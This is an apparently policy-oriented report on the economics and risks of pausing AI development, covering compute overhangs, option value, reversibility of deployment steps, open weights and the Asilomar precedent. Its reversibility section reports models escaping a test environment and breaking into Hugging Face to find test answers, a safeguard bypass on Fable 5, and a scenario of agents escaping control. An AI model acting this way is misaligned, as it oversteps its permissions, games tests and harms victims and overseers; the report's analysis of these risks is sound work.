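| Nothing | 1 | 12 months |
| Algorithms only | 3 | 6.7 months |
| Chips only | 4 | 5.3 months |
| Both | 12 | none |

In the last row, companies end up where they would have been without a pause, but researchers have missed the chance to study the models in between. The pause may then have made AI more dangerous. Actual pauses would probably fall in the middle of the table, because researchers find it harder to improve algorithms when they can't test them in large training runs, and companies buy fewer chips if they can't use them. Governments could also let companies increase training compute in steps, so that the frontier didn't jump all at once.

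There is good evidence that algorithmic improvements accumulate. Carlsmith cites Ho and colleagues (2024), who estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Their estimate covers a period when companies were free to train large models, so it doesn't show how fast algorithms would improve during a pause. OpenAI's sudden improvement in pretraining may be a small example of an overhang, if the forum user gw is right that the company fell behind on scaling and then applied two years of research at once.

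Delays that stop only one part of the work may gain very little time. Anthropic has delayed a pretraining run by six weeks while continuing other research. According to Lifland, the AI Futures Project's forecasting model predicts that this will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's forecasting model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* to test a rule that companies must wait 60 days before using each new AI model for research. In the forecast, the rule delayed superintelligence by about four months, because research continued with only slightly older AI models. They conclude that Amodei's current proposals would not gain the extra year or two he hopes for. Both estimates depend on one group's assumptions about how AI speeds up research, so they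 don't independently confirm each other.

### Secret projects and lost developers

A pause could also push research into hiding. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* records a conversation with antra, a contributor to Anima Labs, who opposes a pause. Antra argues that AI is unusually tempting to develop in secret because it is useful even if nobody else knows about it, whereas weapons of mass destruction work mainly as an open threat. Antra also says that much computing power is already untracked, and that strict regulation would scatter more of it onto black markets. Antra thinks governments could regulate the training of new models for at most three or four years before somebody cheated. The discussion was casual, and antra gave no data for these claims.

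Carlsmith worries about the same problem. He calculates that if algorithms improve at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, a secret project with 10% of the leading developer's compute would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with 1% would take about four and a half years. Across the estimate's confidence interval, the larger project would take between about 17 months and almost four years. Carlsmith expects algorithms to improve more slowly during a pause, and thinks a large coalition of countries that monitored chips could be reasonably confident of preventing the most dangerous projects for at least a few years. He and antra give similar estimates of how long a pause could last, but Carlsmith considers those few years the most valuable for alignment research.

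The fear of cheating has some historical support. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for many years in violation of a treaty that had no effective means of verification. This shows that a government can break an agreement on a large scale when others can't check, but not how well a secret AI project would do without large data centres.

There is less evidence that delay would drive out careful developers. Less careful rivals could take the lead if only careful developers paused, but not if everyone did. Amodei thinks a careful company can also raise standards elsewhere, because competitors copy its safety practices to attract staff. He bases this on his own experience of recruiting, and accepts that the effect is weaker, though still present, when the company isn't in the lead.

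Wolajacy fears instead that investors would leave the whole industry and that progress would then depend on the slow improvement of chips. Losing investors would probably hurt safety research too, since AI companies pay for much of it. But it would also make an overhang less likely, because companies would not have the money to stockpile chips. Irving is not very worried about the economic effects of a pause. He believes people could spend years finding new uses for existing models, although he accepts that they would lose the benefits of better ones.

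### Measuring the safety progress rate

Estimating how fast safety improves would require a test that developers don't train their models to pass. For example, one team could deliberately give models hidden flaws, and another could look for them. Suppose the second team misses 40 flaws out of 100 this year and 30 out of 100 next year, a drop of 10 percentage points. With so few flaws, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from about −3 to 23 points, so the team may not have improved. With 400 flaws each year and the same percentages, the interval would be about 3 to 17 points.

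The models will also change during the year. If next year's methods miss 30% of the flaws in this year's models but still miss 40% of those in next year's, the methods have improved, but the models have become harder to inspect just as quickly. Researchers would then gain ground during a pause but not during another year at full speed. To find this out, they would have to test both years' methods on both years' models. Repeating the test over several generations would show how often methods developed on weaker models fail on stronger ones, which is probably as close as anyone can get to testing Irving's fear before models pass human level.

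Someone would still have to judge how much a lower share of missed flaws reduces the chance of catastrophe. Forecasters could help by giving two probabilities of catastrophe, one for a launch on the date they expect and one for a launch a year later. The published estimates of 2 to 20%, or of 90% and above, give only a single probability, so they don't show how much safer the forecasters think an extra year would make AI.

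## Valuing the chance to wait and learn

Extra time can be valuable even if nobody makes AI any safer, because people may learn how dangerous a system is before they launch it. Waiting loses a little time if the system turns out to be harmless, but it keeps people from launching one that turns out to be deadly. Economists use the term "option value" for the added value of keeping a choice open until more is known. They developed the idea in the 1970s to decide what to do with wild land, and later applied it to factories.

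### Forests and factories

*Environmental preservation, uncertainty, and irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) studies choices such as whether to develop a piece of wilderness. The wilderness can't be recovered once someone builds on it, so leaving it alone for now keeps both options open until people learn more about what it is worth.

Let *P* be the later value of a piece of land if people preserve it, and *D* its later value if they develop it. People who wait will see the actual values before they choose, so waiting is worth E[max(*P*, *D*)]. Cost-benefit analysts used to replace the uncertain values with their averages, as Fisher (1997) explains in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. That method gives max(E[*P*], E[*D*]), which is never more and usually less. The difference is the option value, and it exists even for people who don't mind risk.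 Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar conclusion about a ring road around Paris that would have destroyed public forests. He proved that planners who rely on averages make irreversible decisions too often.

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives an example from business. A factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $100 today, and next year the price will change permanently to $150 or $50, with equal probability. At a 10% interest rate, building now brings an expected profit of $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises brings an expected $386, so the firm should wait, even though building now is profitable on average. If the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build at once, because the lost year of sales would then matter more than the chance to avoid building before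 a price fall.

Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* develops this approach at book length, and Fisher showed that their option value is mathematically the same as the environmental one. This value can be large. Simulations with ordinary figures in McDonald and Siegel's *The Value of Waiting to Invest* showed that firms may do best to wait until a project's benefits are twice its cost.

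### A system that may be harmful

The same reasoning applies to an AI system. In an illustration made for this report, the system is worth 100 if it is benign and −300 if it is harmful, with a 20% chance of harm. Waiting a year loses 5% of whatever the system would have been worth.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Launch now, with no way back | 20 |
| Wait a year for tests that reveal the truth | 76 |
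| Wait a year for tests that catch half of harmful systems | 47.5 |
| Wait a year and learn nothing | 19 |
| Launch now, with the power to withdraw the system at a cost of 10 | 78 |

Launching now is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300, or 20, so people should launch if the choice is now or never. If perfect tests were a year away, they could wait and launch only a benign system, which makes waiting worth 0.95 × 80, or 76. Compared with launching now, the year's delay subtracts 1 and the knowledge adds 57.

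An irreversible launch is therefore justified only if it is better than both never launching and launching later with more information. Being able to wait greatly lowers the risk that people should accept. If the choice is now or never, launching is worthwhile when the chance of harm is below 25%, but if perfect tests will be ready in a year, launching immediately is best only when that chance is below about 1.6%.

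In this example, waiting for tests is worthwhile even if they catch just 2% of harmful systems, because the delay does so little harm. False alarms are a bigger problem. If the tests catch half of harmful systems but also reject more than about 36% of benign ones, people would do better to launch immediately.

Greater uncertainty also makes waiting more valuable. If the system were worth 200 when benign and −700 when harmful, launching now would still be worth 20 on average, but waiting for perfect tests would be worth 152 instead of 76. So the wide disagreement among experts about how likely a catastrophe is gives a reason to learn more before launching, even for someone whose own estimate is fairly low.

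The advice reverses in the last row of the table, where launching now beats waiting for perfect tests if people can withdraw a harmful system for less than 20. This assumes that they notice the harm in time and that the system doesn't stop them, so the result depends on which steps in AI development people can undo.

### Why adoption might start slowly and speed up

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how quickly the sectors of an economy should switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may bring a disaster, such as widespread misuse. After a disaster, some of the sectors using the new technology can't switch back. The damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become, because they assume that a more capable technology can also do more harm.

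Society learns just by waiting. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at random, so each year without one is weak evidence that none is coming. In the paper's numerical example, the average arrival rate is 5% a year, and the estimated probability that a disaster is coming falls from 20% to 13% after ten quiet years, 8% after twenty and 3% after forty.

A sector should switch once another year's gain from the new technology exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck with it. Sectors where a disaster would do the least damage should switch first. The damage a sector can reasonably risk is roughly inversely proportional to the probability of disaster, so a fall in that probability from 2% to 1% about doubles the acceptable damage, while a fall from 20% to 19% barely changes it. Adoption should therefore start slowly and speed up once people are fairly sure the technology is safe.

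Acemoglu and Lensman report that when the old technology improves by 2% a year, a new one that improves by 2.6% a year is fully adopted after about 40 years, and one that improves by 3.8% after almost 60. Applying their formula to the same figures gives a more detailed timetable.

| Best date for adoption | 2.6% yearly improvement | 3.8% yearly improvement |
|---|---|---|
| First sector | year 18 | year 9 |
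| Half of all sectors | year 35 | year 48 |
| All sectors | year 43 | year 59 |

The faster-growing technology should start earlier because it overtakes the old one sooner, but it should then spread more slowly. This is partly because the possible damage grows along with the technology. At the paper's 4% discount rate, permanent damage that grows by 2.6% a year adds up to about 71 times its first-year amount, while damage that grows by 3.8% adds up to 500 times. Faster growth also puts more of the benefits further in the future, so waiting a few years gives up a smaller share of them.

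This is the paper's most striking result, but it depends heavily on the model's assumptions. Raising the discount rate from 4% to 5% reverses the order, making full adoption best after about 32 years for the faster technology and 36 for the slower one. Acemoglu and Lensman show that faster growth calls for more adoption in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output. They also warn that any chance of large damage justifies a longer delay, even if the expected damage is small.

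Their model covers only the adoption of AI. In the model, the technology improves at the same rate whether or not anybody adopts it, so it can't be used to work out how fast the frontier should move. It does suggest that if the frontier speeds up and the possible harms are large and lasting, people may need to be more careful about where they use the technology. Companies are unlikely to be careful enough by themselves. In the model, a firm that bears only part of the damage from a disaster adopts the technology too early.

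### Learning from use

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a society that doesn't use the new technology learns about its dangers just as fast as one that uses it everywhere. They defend this as a simplification, since people can often recognise a possible misuse before a technology is widespread. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) argues that their case for delay depends on this assumption, because people learn nothing by waiting if harms show up only when people use AI.

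Gans's own model has two periods. The more widely people use AI in the first, the more likely they are to discover any harm before the second. Suppose that a system brings a gain of 100 a year if it is benign and a loss of 300 a year if it is harmful. Using it everywhere for a year is certain to reveal any harm, and people can then withdraw it. With a 30% chance of harm, the first year loses 20 on average. But there is a 70% chance that the system proves benign and brings another 100 in the second year, worth 95 after a 5% discount. The trial is therefore worth 46.5 on average, whereas adopting the system would not be worthwhile if people learned nothing from the first year. In this example, trying it is worthwhile up to a 39% chance of harm.

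If people can't withdraw the system, it is often best to introduce it in only some places. With a 20% chance of harm, they should use it in about two thirds of places in the first year, whereas they should use it everywhere if they couldn't learn anything. With a 28% chance, they should use it in about 42% of places, whereas without learning they shouldn't use it at all. Gans finds the same pattern in general when he compares the best first-period adoption with what it would be if people could learn nothing.

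| How people learn | If they can withdraw AI | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| By using it | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists may adopt faster |
| In the laboratory | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists don't change |

An optimist here is someone who would adopt AI even without learning more.

Laboratory tests work well for drugs and building materials, which behave much the same after people start using them. They are less informative when the effects depend on how people respond. Gans gives the example of generative AI in schools. It may discourage students at first because it makes their work harder to assess, but it may later give them personal tutoring. A short trial could show the discouragement and miss the benefit of tutoring. A social media algorithm might look harmless in a trial but change people's behaviour when millions use it.

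Gans makes a good case when the harms are ones like job losses, misinformation and cybersecurity problems, which he says are his main concern. In his model, harm is proportional to use, so a small trial can do only a little damage. That may not be true of a superintelligent system, which might cause its greatest harm from a single data centre. If a trial led to human extinction, nobody would be left to apply what it had shown. His argument is therefore stronger for releasing today's models to customers than for launching superintelligence.

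*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how firms adopt AI, adds a paid, limited pilot as a third option between waiting and full deployment. In the earlier illustration, tests that caught half of harmful systems made waiting worth 47.5. If a pilot costs 5 and reveals for certain whether the system is harmful, waiting is worth 71. Even if a harmful system could escape from the pilot and do its full damage, the pilot would still be better than the tests as long as the chance of escape was below about 39%. Good containment can therefore be worth paying for because it helps people learn, as well as because it protects them.

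Useful trials also need an alternative to fall back on. Gans notes that military priorities shaped the choice of nuclear reactor designs, and that the industry kept using those designs although others might have been safer or more efficient. If every AI company uses the same design and regulators discover that it is dangerous, the companies may have nothing to switch to. He suggests that governments fund research on designs that the market neglects.

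Koh and Sanguanmoo combine learning by waiting and learning by use. In their model, people who hold a technology back today can still stop it tomorrow if bad news arrives, but they lose some of the benefit if the news is good. They find that when regulators don't know how a company learns or how much risk it is willing to take, the best protection is to cap how far the technology may advance in each period and adjust the cap as evidence arrives. This is also the only policy offering that protection that regulators would always have reason to keep following later.

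They think the 2023 call for a pause now looks premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from them. The point about learning is fair, but the lack of harm is weak evidence, since launching the system in the illustration is a mistake if good tests are a year away, even though it turns out well 80% of the time.

Learning by use is also difficult to apply at the frontier, because somebody has to build a more capable model before anyone can study it, and building it produces knowledge that others can use. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) treats research as irreversible because people who have learned to build bombs will always know how.

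Learning early isn't always best, either. Stronger models may help with the research, and Gan adds that earlier findings lose value as models change. Suppose a study done now would produce 10 units of protection in this generation of models and 5 in the next, while the same study done on the next generation would produce none in this generation and 8 in the next. If the danger during the studies themselves is small, studying later is better only when the next generation is more than about 3.3 times as dangerous as this one.

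### Options that waiting closes

Delay can also be irreversible. In the illustration, everyone lost 5% by waiting a year, but a dying patient may lose everything. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that people who delay sometimes miss an opportunity, and that reversibility is a matter of degree.

Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, weighs the unrecoverable cost of a pollution policy against the permanent damage from delaying it. In one example, the policy has an unrecoverable cost of $2 billion and expected benefits of $2.5 billion. Waiting ten years, then adopting it only if the pollution proves costly, is still better than adopting it at once, by $87 million. If the pollution fades half as quickly, so that more of the damage is permanent, adopting the policy at once is better by $162 million. Option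 value can thus be a reason to delay a slowdown of AI as well as a launch. This reason for delaying a slowdown is weaker if governments can easily lift it than if it closes laboratories and scatters their staff.

A pause might also never end, as some bans have outlasted the reasons for them. In the illustration, with a 20% risk of catastrophe and perfect tests, waiting is better than launching now unless the chance of a permanent halt is above 74%. If the risk is only 2%, launching now is better once that chance is just over 1%. Two people who think a permanent halt is equally likely can therefore reasonably disagree about a pause because they estimate different risks of catastrophe.

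Losing a lead to a rival is harder to judge, because it may hurt a company without hurting humanity. If the rival would launch an equally safe system a year later, the world gets a value of 19 instead of 20, so it loses little when the careful developer waits. The danger is that the rival is less careful. If its system had a 40% chance of being harmful, it would be worth −57 on average after a year. Waiting for perfect tests would then be better only if the chance of the rival launching first was below about 42%.

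### Waiting without a plan to learn

The option to postpone is valuable only because people expect to learn something, as Fisher emphasises. The OECD likewise says that option value requires an opportunity to gather information, as well as uncertainty and irreversibility. A delay without research or monitoring has no option value, though it may have other benefits.

It also has no natural end. The next table uses the illustration's starting figures to compare learning nothing with running tests that catch half of the remaining harmful systems each year.

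| Years of waiting | Value if nobody learns anything | Value with yearly tests | Chance that a system which passes is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20% |
| 1 | 19 | 47.5 | 11% |
| 2 | 18.1 | 58.7 | 5.9% |
| 3 | 17.1 | 62.2 | 3.0% |
| 4 | 16.3 | 62.1 | 1.5% |
| 5 | 15.5 | 60.5 | 0.8% |

With yearly tests, the best plan is to wait three years and then launch any system that has passed. People who learn nothing have the same reason to wait in the fifth year as in the first, so if uncertainty alone justified waiting at the start, it would justify waiting forever, even as the benefits shrink.

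Supporters of an indefinite halt have a good answer to the objection that they lack a plan for learning, if they think the danger is great enough. Launching this system is worse than doing nothing if the chance of harm is above 25%, so someone who puts that chance at 90% should oppose a launch whether or not they expect to learn more. The objection is serious only for those who would otherwise consider the risk worth taking. But even someone who expects disaster has reason to want research, because it is the only way to discover that they were wrong.

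A learning plan should name the question researchers will try to answer, the tests they will use, and the results that would lead to a launch, a longer wait or a permanent stop. Developers and governments should agree on these criteria before testing begins. If a company would launch its system even after a failed test, the test can't change the outcome, and a year spent running it reduces the 20 in the illustration to 19.

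## Sorting steps by how easily they can be undone

In the earlier illustration, launching at once beat waiting for perfect tests only because people could easily withdraw a harmful system. That advantage disappears if withdrawal fails more than about 3% of the time. Whether withdrawal works depends on what people have done with the system by then. A company can switch off a chatbot that runs on its own servers, but it can't retrieve a model that strangers have copied. People can therefore move quickly through the steps in AI development that they can undo and slow down before the ones they can't.

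An irreversible step is one that people can't undo, or can undo only with a sacrifice nearly as great as the harm. Three questions help to identify one.

1. Can anyone reverse the step technically?
2. Will anyone still have the power and the will to reverse it?
3. How much harm will happen first?

A bad answer to any of these questions is enough to make a step dangerous. Suppose there is a 99% chance that a shutdown switch will work, an 80% chance that somebody will agree to use it, and a 70% chance that they will do so in time. The switch then prevents the harm only about 55% of the time, although an engineer who tested the switch alone would report 99%.

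### Steps inside the company

Training a model is technically easy to reverse, because its developer can delete the model or lock it away. But the people who trained it still know how to make another, and deleting it achieves little if thieves have already copied it. The developer also has to notice that something is wrong. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI trained models for months while the models had access to what was in effect a shared message board, and that it found out only after the Hugging Face break-in.

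That break-in happened while OpenAI was using its models internally. In July 2026 the company was testing how well several of them could carry out cyberattacks with some of the usual safeguards turned off. According to OpenAI (2026), the models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find the answers to the test.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models. It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials and informed law enforcement. OpenAI locked away the most capable model involved and tightened its controls, accepting that this would slow research. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* names Modal Labs as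 a second victim and reports Altman's remark that the incident forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

Most of this damage was repairable, although nobody can make a copied dataset secret again. The most capable model involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a rule that applied only at release would not have covered it.

Proposed US legislation may leave a similar gap. On 23 July two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, citing the Hugging Face break-in as an example of the danger. The bill would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models when the Secretary of Homeland Security orders it. But as *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out, the bill's reporting duty covers only events outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", so a company might not have to report a similar incident.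 Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, wants companies to be required to report incidents and outsiders to know more about how companies use their models internally.

Using a model to build its successor is harder to reverse. The company can delete the successor, but by then the older model's work may be spread throughout the company's code and training data. Claude writes more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code, Axios reports, so finding and replacing everything a flawed version had written would be a huge job.

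Faster progress would make the job bigger. The policy writer Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects full automation to bring a leap like the one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 at least once a day, instead of every three to six months. If a company took ten days to discover a flaw, at the old speed it would usually find it before building a successor, but at Hammond's speed it would have ten flawed successors to trace. His forecast is extreme, but a compulsory waiting period before a model may build its successor would be useful at much lower speeds too.

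### A service that the owner can switch off

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Three days later, after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended the models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the models returned the next day.

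Anthropic also repaired the safeguards in the meantime. It trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless requests more often. A developer can't make this kind of repair to copies of a model that run on other people's computers.

The withdrawal was easy partly because the models had been available for only three days, so few customers could have come to depend on them. It also did little to remove the ability that worried the government. When Anthropic tried to reproduce the one attack demonstrated in Amazon's report, every model it tested succeeded, including older and weaker ones and one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in finding this. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) also argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while similar abilities were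 available elsewhere.

The government was clearly able to force a withdrawal, but the legal basis for doing so is disputed. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress objects that the administration took control of releases without explicit authority from Congress. The think tank accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model temporarily, and wants Congress to grant that power and require disclosure and court review. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026), its vice president for technology policy, noted in October that the administration had still not published its framework for frontier models. If companies can't tell when or on what grounds the government may order a withdrawal, they may fight the next order in court while the model keeps running.

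### Publishing weights and methods

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model or change it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced the model on 23 October 2026. Moonshot offered it as a service that day and promised to release the weights by 4 November, so for up to 12 days it could still have decided not to release them. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that anyone can now download them from Hugging Face. Moonshot could take down that page, but this would not remove the copies people have already downloaded.

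The company did take one precaution before publishing, removing material about cyberattacks from the training data (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3% of tasks. A version of the new model trained on the full data solved 90.5%, and the published version solved 81%. The precaution therefore reduced the improvement by about a sixth, and somebody with a copy could try to train the missing skills back in.

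Governments had a similarly short time to examine Kimi K3 in July. Moonshot offered it as a service on the 16th and planned to publish the weights by the 27th. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by British and American government institutes, found that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. The assessment came out on the 23rd, four days before the deadline, but neither government had much power over Moonshot.

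Even if a company keeps its model's weights secret, similar abilities can soon become public. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* cites a British estimate that open models are four to seven months behind the frontier, and a warning that their growing hacking skills create a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". This happens partly through distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the outputs of another developer's model. Abilities copied this way may remain public even if the company switches off its own service.

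Publishing a training method is at least as final as publishing weights, since nobody can make its readers forget it. The harm usually takes longer to arrive because anyone who wants to use the method still needs chips and skilled staff. But a good method can improve many later generations of models, while published weights become less important as better models appear. Governments would also struggle to prevent publication. US law allows the government to classify sensitive nuclear research, but a similar scheme for AI would run into the constitutional protection of speech.

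### Infrastructure, weapons and decisions nobody can check

An electricity company can remove an AI system that controls its grid if it has kept the old equipment and people who know how to use it. If it hasn't, removing the system could cause a blackout. A fault in the system can also do serious damage within minutes, before anyone decides what to do.

With weapons, the first obstacle to reversal is likely to be a lack of will. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying of AI development in general, "We can't pause", because China wouldn't. A government that thinks this way about research will be even less willing to give up AI weapons that it believes its rival has. The developer may not have much say either. According to the Center for American Progress, Anthropic tried to negotiate its contract for AI services on classified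 systems, and the administration has since fought in court to designate the company a "supply chain risk".

Letting AI systems make decisions that people can no longer check does badly on all three questions. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* warns that an AI system could eventually do the work of entire bureaucracies. A wicked official acting alone can do limited damage, but AI systems could act together at superhuman speed and hide what they had done. If people can't tell good decisions from bad ones, they won't know that there is anything to reverse. Axios reports a more extreme scenario imagined by Dean Ball, in which AI agents earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks, so that nobody controls a switch that could stop them.

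### The steps compared

The ratings below are rough judgements based on these cases.

| Step | Can people reverse it technically? | Will anyone have the power and will? | Possible harm first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model | Yes, though the know-how remains | Yes, usually | Low, unless it escapes or thieves copy it |
| Using it inside the company | Yes | Yes, but less as staff rely on it | Moderate and rising |
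| Using it to build its successor | Partly | Less with each generation | High and hard to notice |
| Offering it as a service | Yes, very quickly | Yes at first, less as customers rely on it | Moderate |
| Publishing its weights | No | Nobody has the power | Depends on the model, and lasts for years |
| Publishing the method | No | Nobody has the power | Slow, but can affect many later models |
| Building it into infrastructure or weapons | Slowly and expensively | Doubtful, especially with rivals | High and sudden |
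| Handing it decisions nobody can check | Perhaps | Very doubtful | Possibly unlimited |

A public service is easier to withdraw than a chain of successor models that the public doesn't see, so steps don't become steadily harder to undo as a model moves from the laboratory to the public. In June the US government intervened at one of the most reversible steps in the table. A cautious company might release hosted models at today's speed but check them for much longer before letting them build their successors.

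The second and third columns aren't enough to set a speed, because an irreversible step can be harmless. Nobody can recall the weights of a small model that translates restaurant menus once they are released, but releasing them does no harm. Developers should wait a very long time before releasing the weights of a model that could help somebody start a pandemic, even if most users would do nothing wrong with them.

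### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The social control of technology*, Collingridge (1980) described a "dilemma of control" that applies to every row of the table. Early on, people can easily change a technology but can't predict its effects on society. By the time they can see the effects, so much depends on the technology that it is hard to change. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that the dilemma arises because many effects appear only when people build products and use them on a large scale.

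Shen (2026) argues that AI makes the dilemma worse because it changes quickly, spreads across many industries and works in ways outsiders can't see. This is probably true of infrastructure and published weights. Hosted models, however, can avoid the dilemma, because a company can switch off or repair a model for all its users at once, whereas a carmaker that finds a dangerous fault has to recall millions of cars. People can therefore learn from wide use while they still have control, as long as the company keeps the weights private and customers can manage without the model for a while.

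According to Futures Garden's *Collingridge Dilemma*, Collingridge wanted people to design technologies that they could correct later, and to introduce them in small steps with feedback after each. He preferred this to better forecasting, which would also help with the dilemma. His approach works well for AI services, but less well if the first serious failure is a catastrophe or if the small steps add up to something that nobody would have agreed to at the start.

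### When reversible steps add up

Suppose a firm has 100 programmers. Each year it hands a tenth of the original work to AI and lets ten programmers go.

| Years | Programmers left | Extra work each to take back the latest step | Extra work each to take back everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 11% | 11% |
| 3 | 70 | 14% | 43% |
| 5 | 50 | 20% | 100% |
| 7 | 30 | 33% | 233% |

In the fifth year, the firm could undo the latest step with some overtime, but to undo all five, every programmer would have to do the work of two. By the seventh year, the firm would need to hire more programmers, and if other firms had taken the same steps, there might be few left to hire.

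Anthropic may already be some way along this path. If Claude writes 80% of the company's code, people there would have to write five times as much code as they do now to replace it. That overstates the difficulty, because some of Claude's code is probably work that nobody would have bothered to do by hand. Still, a company that can't easily work without its model will be reluctant to switch it off on weak evidence, and early evidence of a dangerous flaw is likely to be weak.

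The same thing can happen to a whole country. Roughly 40% of the stock market is tied to hopes for AI, by Axios' count, so a government that shut down widely used models would also reduce many people's savings. Investors and employers can each make sensible choices that, after some years, leave the government afraid to use its legal power to shut the models down, even though nobody decided to give up control.

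People can prevent some of this by measuring each step against the original starting point instead of against last year. The firm in the table could decide never to go below 70 programmers, so that it could still return fully to working without AI if each programmer did 43% more work. It could also practise working without AI for a few days every year. Both precautions cost money, and a firm whose competitors don't take them may be tempted to drop them.

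### The case for publishing weights anyway

On 24 July 2026 a group of technology companies published an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging Washington not to restrict open models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) lists Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI among the signers and says the surprisingly strong Kimi K3 prompted the letter. The signers accept that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argue that open models let universities and small firms use advanced AI cheaply, keep a few suppliers from dominating the market, and let many more people look for faults.

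They also say that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. The Hugging Face incident supports this. When the company tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open model that it could run on its own computers, to work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, and no sensitive data left the company. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, but it says plainly that this experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted ones.

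The June withdrawal is another argument for openness. Customers worldwide lost two models for almost three weeks because of one government's order. The ability to switch a model off protects people if whoever controls it acts wisely, but a bad decision leaves customers helpless. Someone with their own copy of the model does not face that danger.

In a statement of Anthropic's position, Amodei agrees that open models without dangerous abilities are a public good, and says he never wanted a ban. He disputes the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His example is biology, where a capable model might quickly help somebody turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years. He wants safety tests to be compulsory before any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, is released.

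Much therefore depends on how quickly defenders can respond. Software companies can often repair a flaw within days of learning about it, so publishing a model that finds flaws may leave everyone safer after a dangerous few weeks. Vaccinating eight billion people would take longer than that. The success with GLM-5.2 is also limited evidence about stronger models, since GLM-5.2 scored only 24% on the British and American institutes' test of how well models build attacks, below even Kimi K3's 32%.

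A longer gap between offering a model as a service and publishing its weights would keep many of the benefits of openness. Moonshot allowed about 11 days for K3 and 12 for K3.1 Pro. With six months, outside testers could finish their work, software companies could use the hosted model to fix their products, and Moonshot could still cancel publication if the results were bad. Universities and small firms would have to pay for the service or use a model six months older. Investigators like those at Hugging Face would lose more, because they needed a model they could run themselves. Developers might give them early copies under strict conditions, but each copy would be another that thieves could steal.

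## Learning from the pause on recombinant DNA

In July 1974, eleven American scientists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different sources, because they feared the results could not be undone. Researchers complied for seven months, agreed on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California, and went back to work. People who want to slow AI often cite the episode because the scientists held back before their field had hurt anyone.

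### Splicing genes in 1973

A gene is a stretch of DNA that usually carries the instructions for one protein. By the early 1970s, biologists had enzymes that cut DNA at particular points. One of them, EcoRI, leaves "sticky" ends, so any two pieces of DNA it has cut can join, even if they come from different species. Researchers could attach a foreign gene to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry, and put it into the gut bacterium *E. coli*. The bacteria then copied the new gene whenever they divided. By the summer of 1973, Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, had used this method to combine two plasmids that each made bacteria resistant to an antibiotic.

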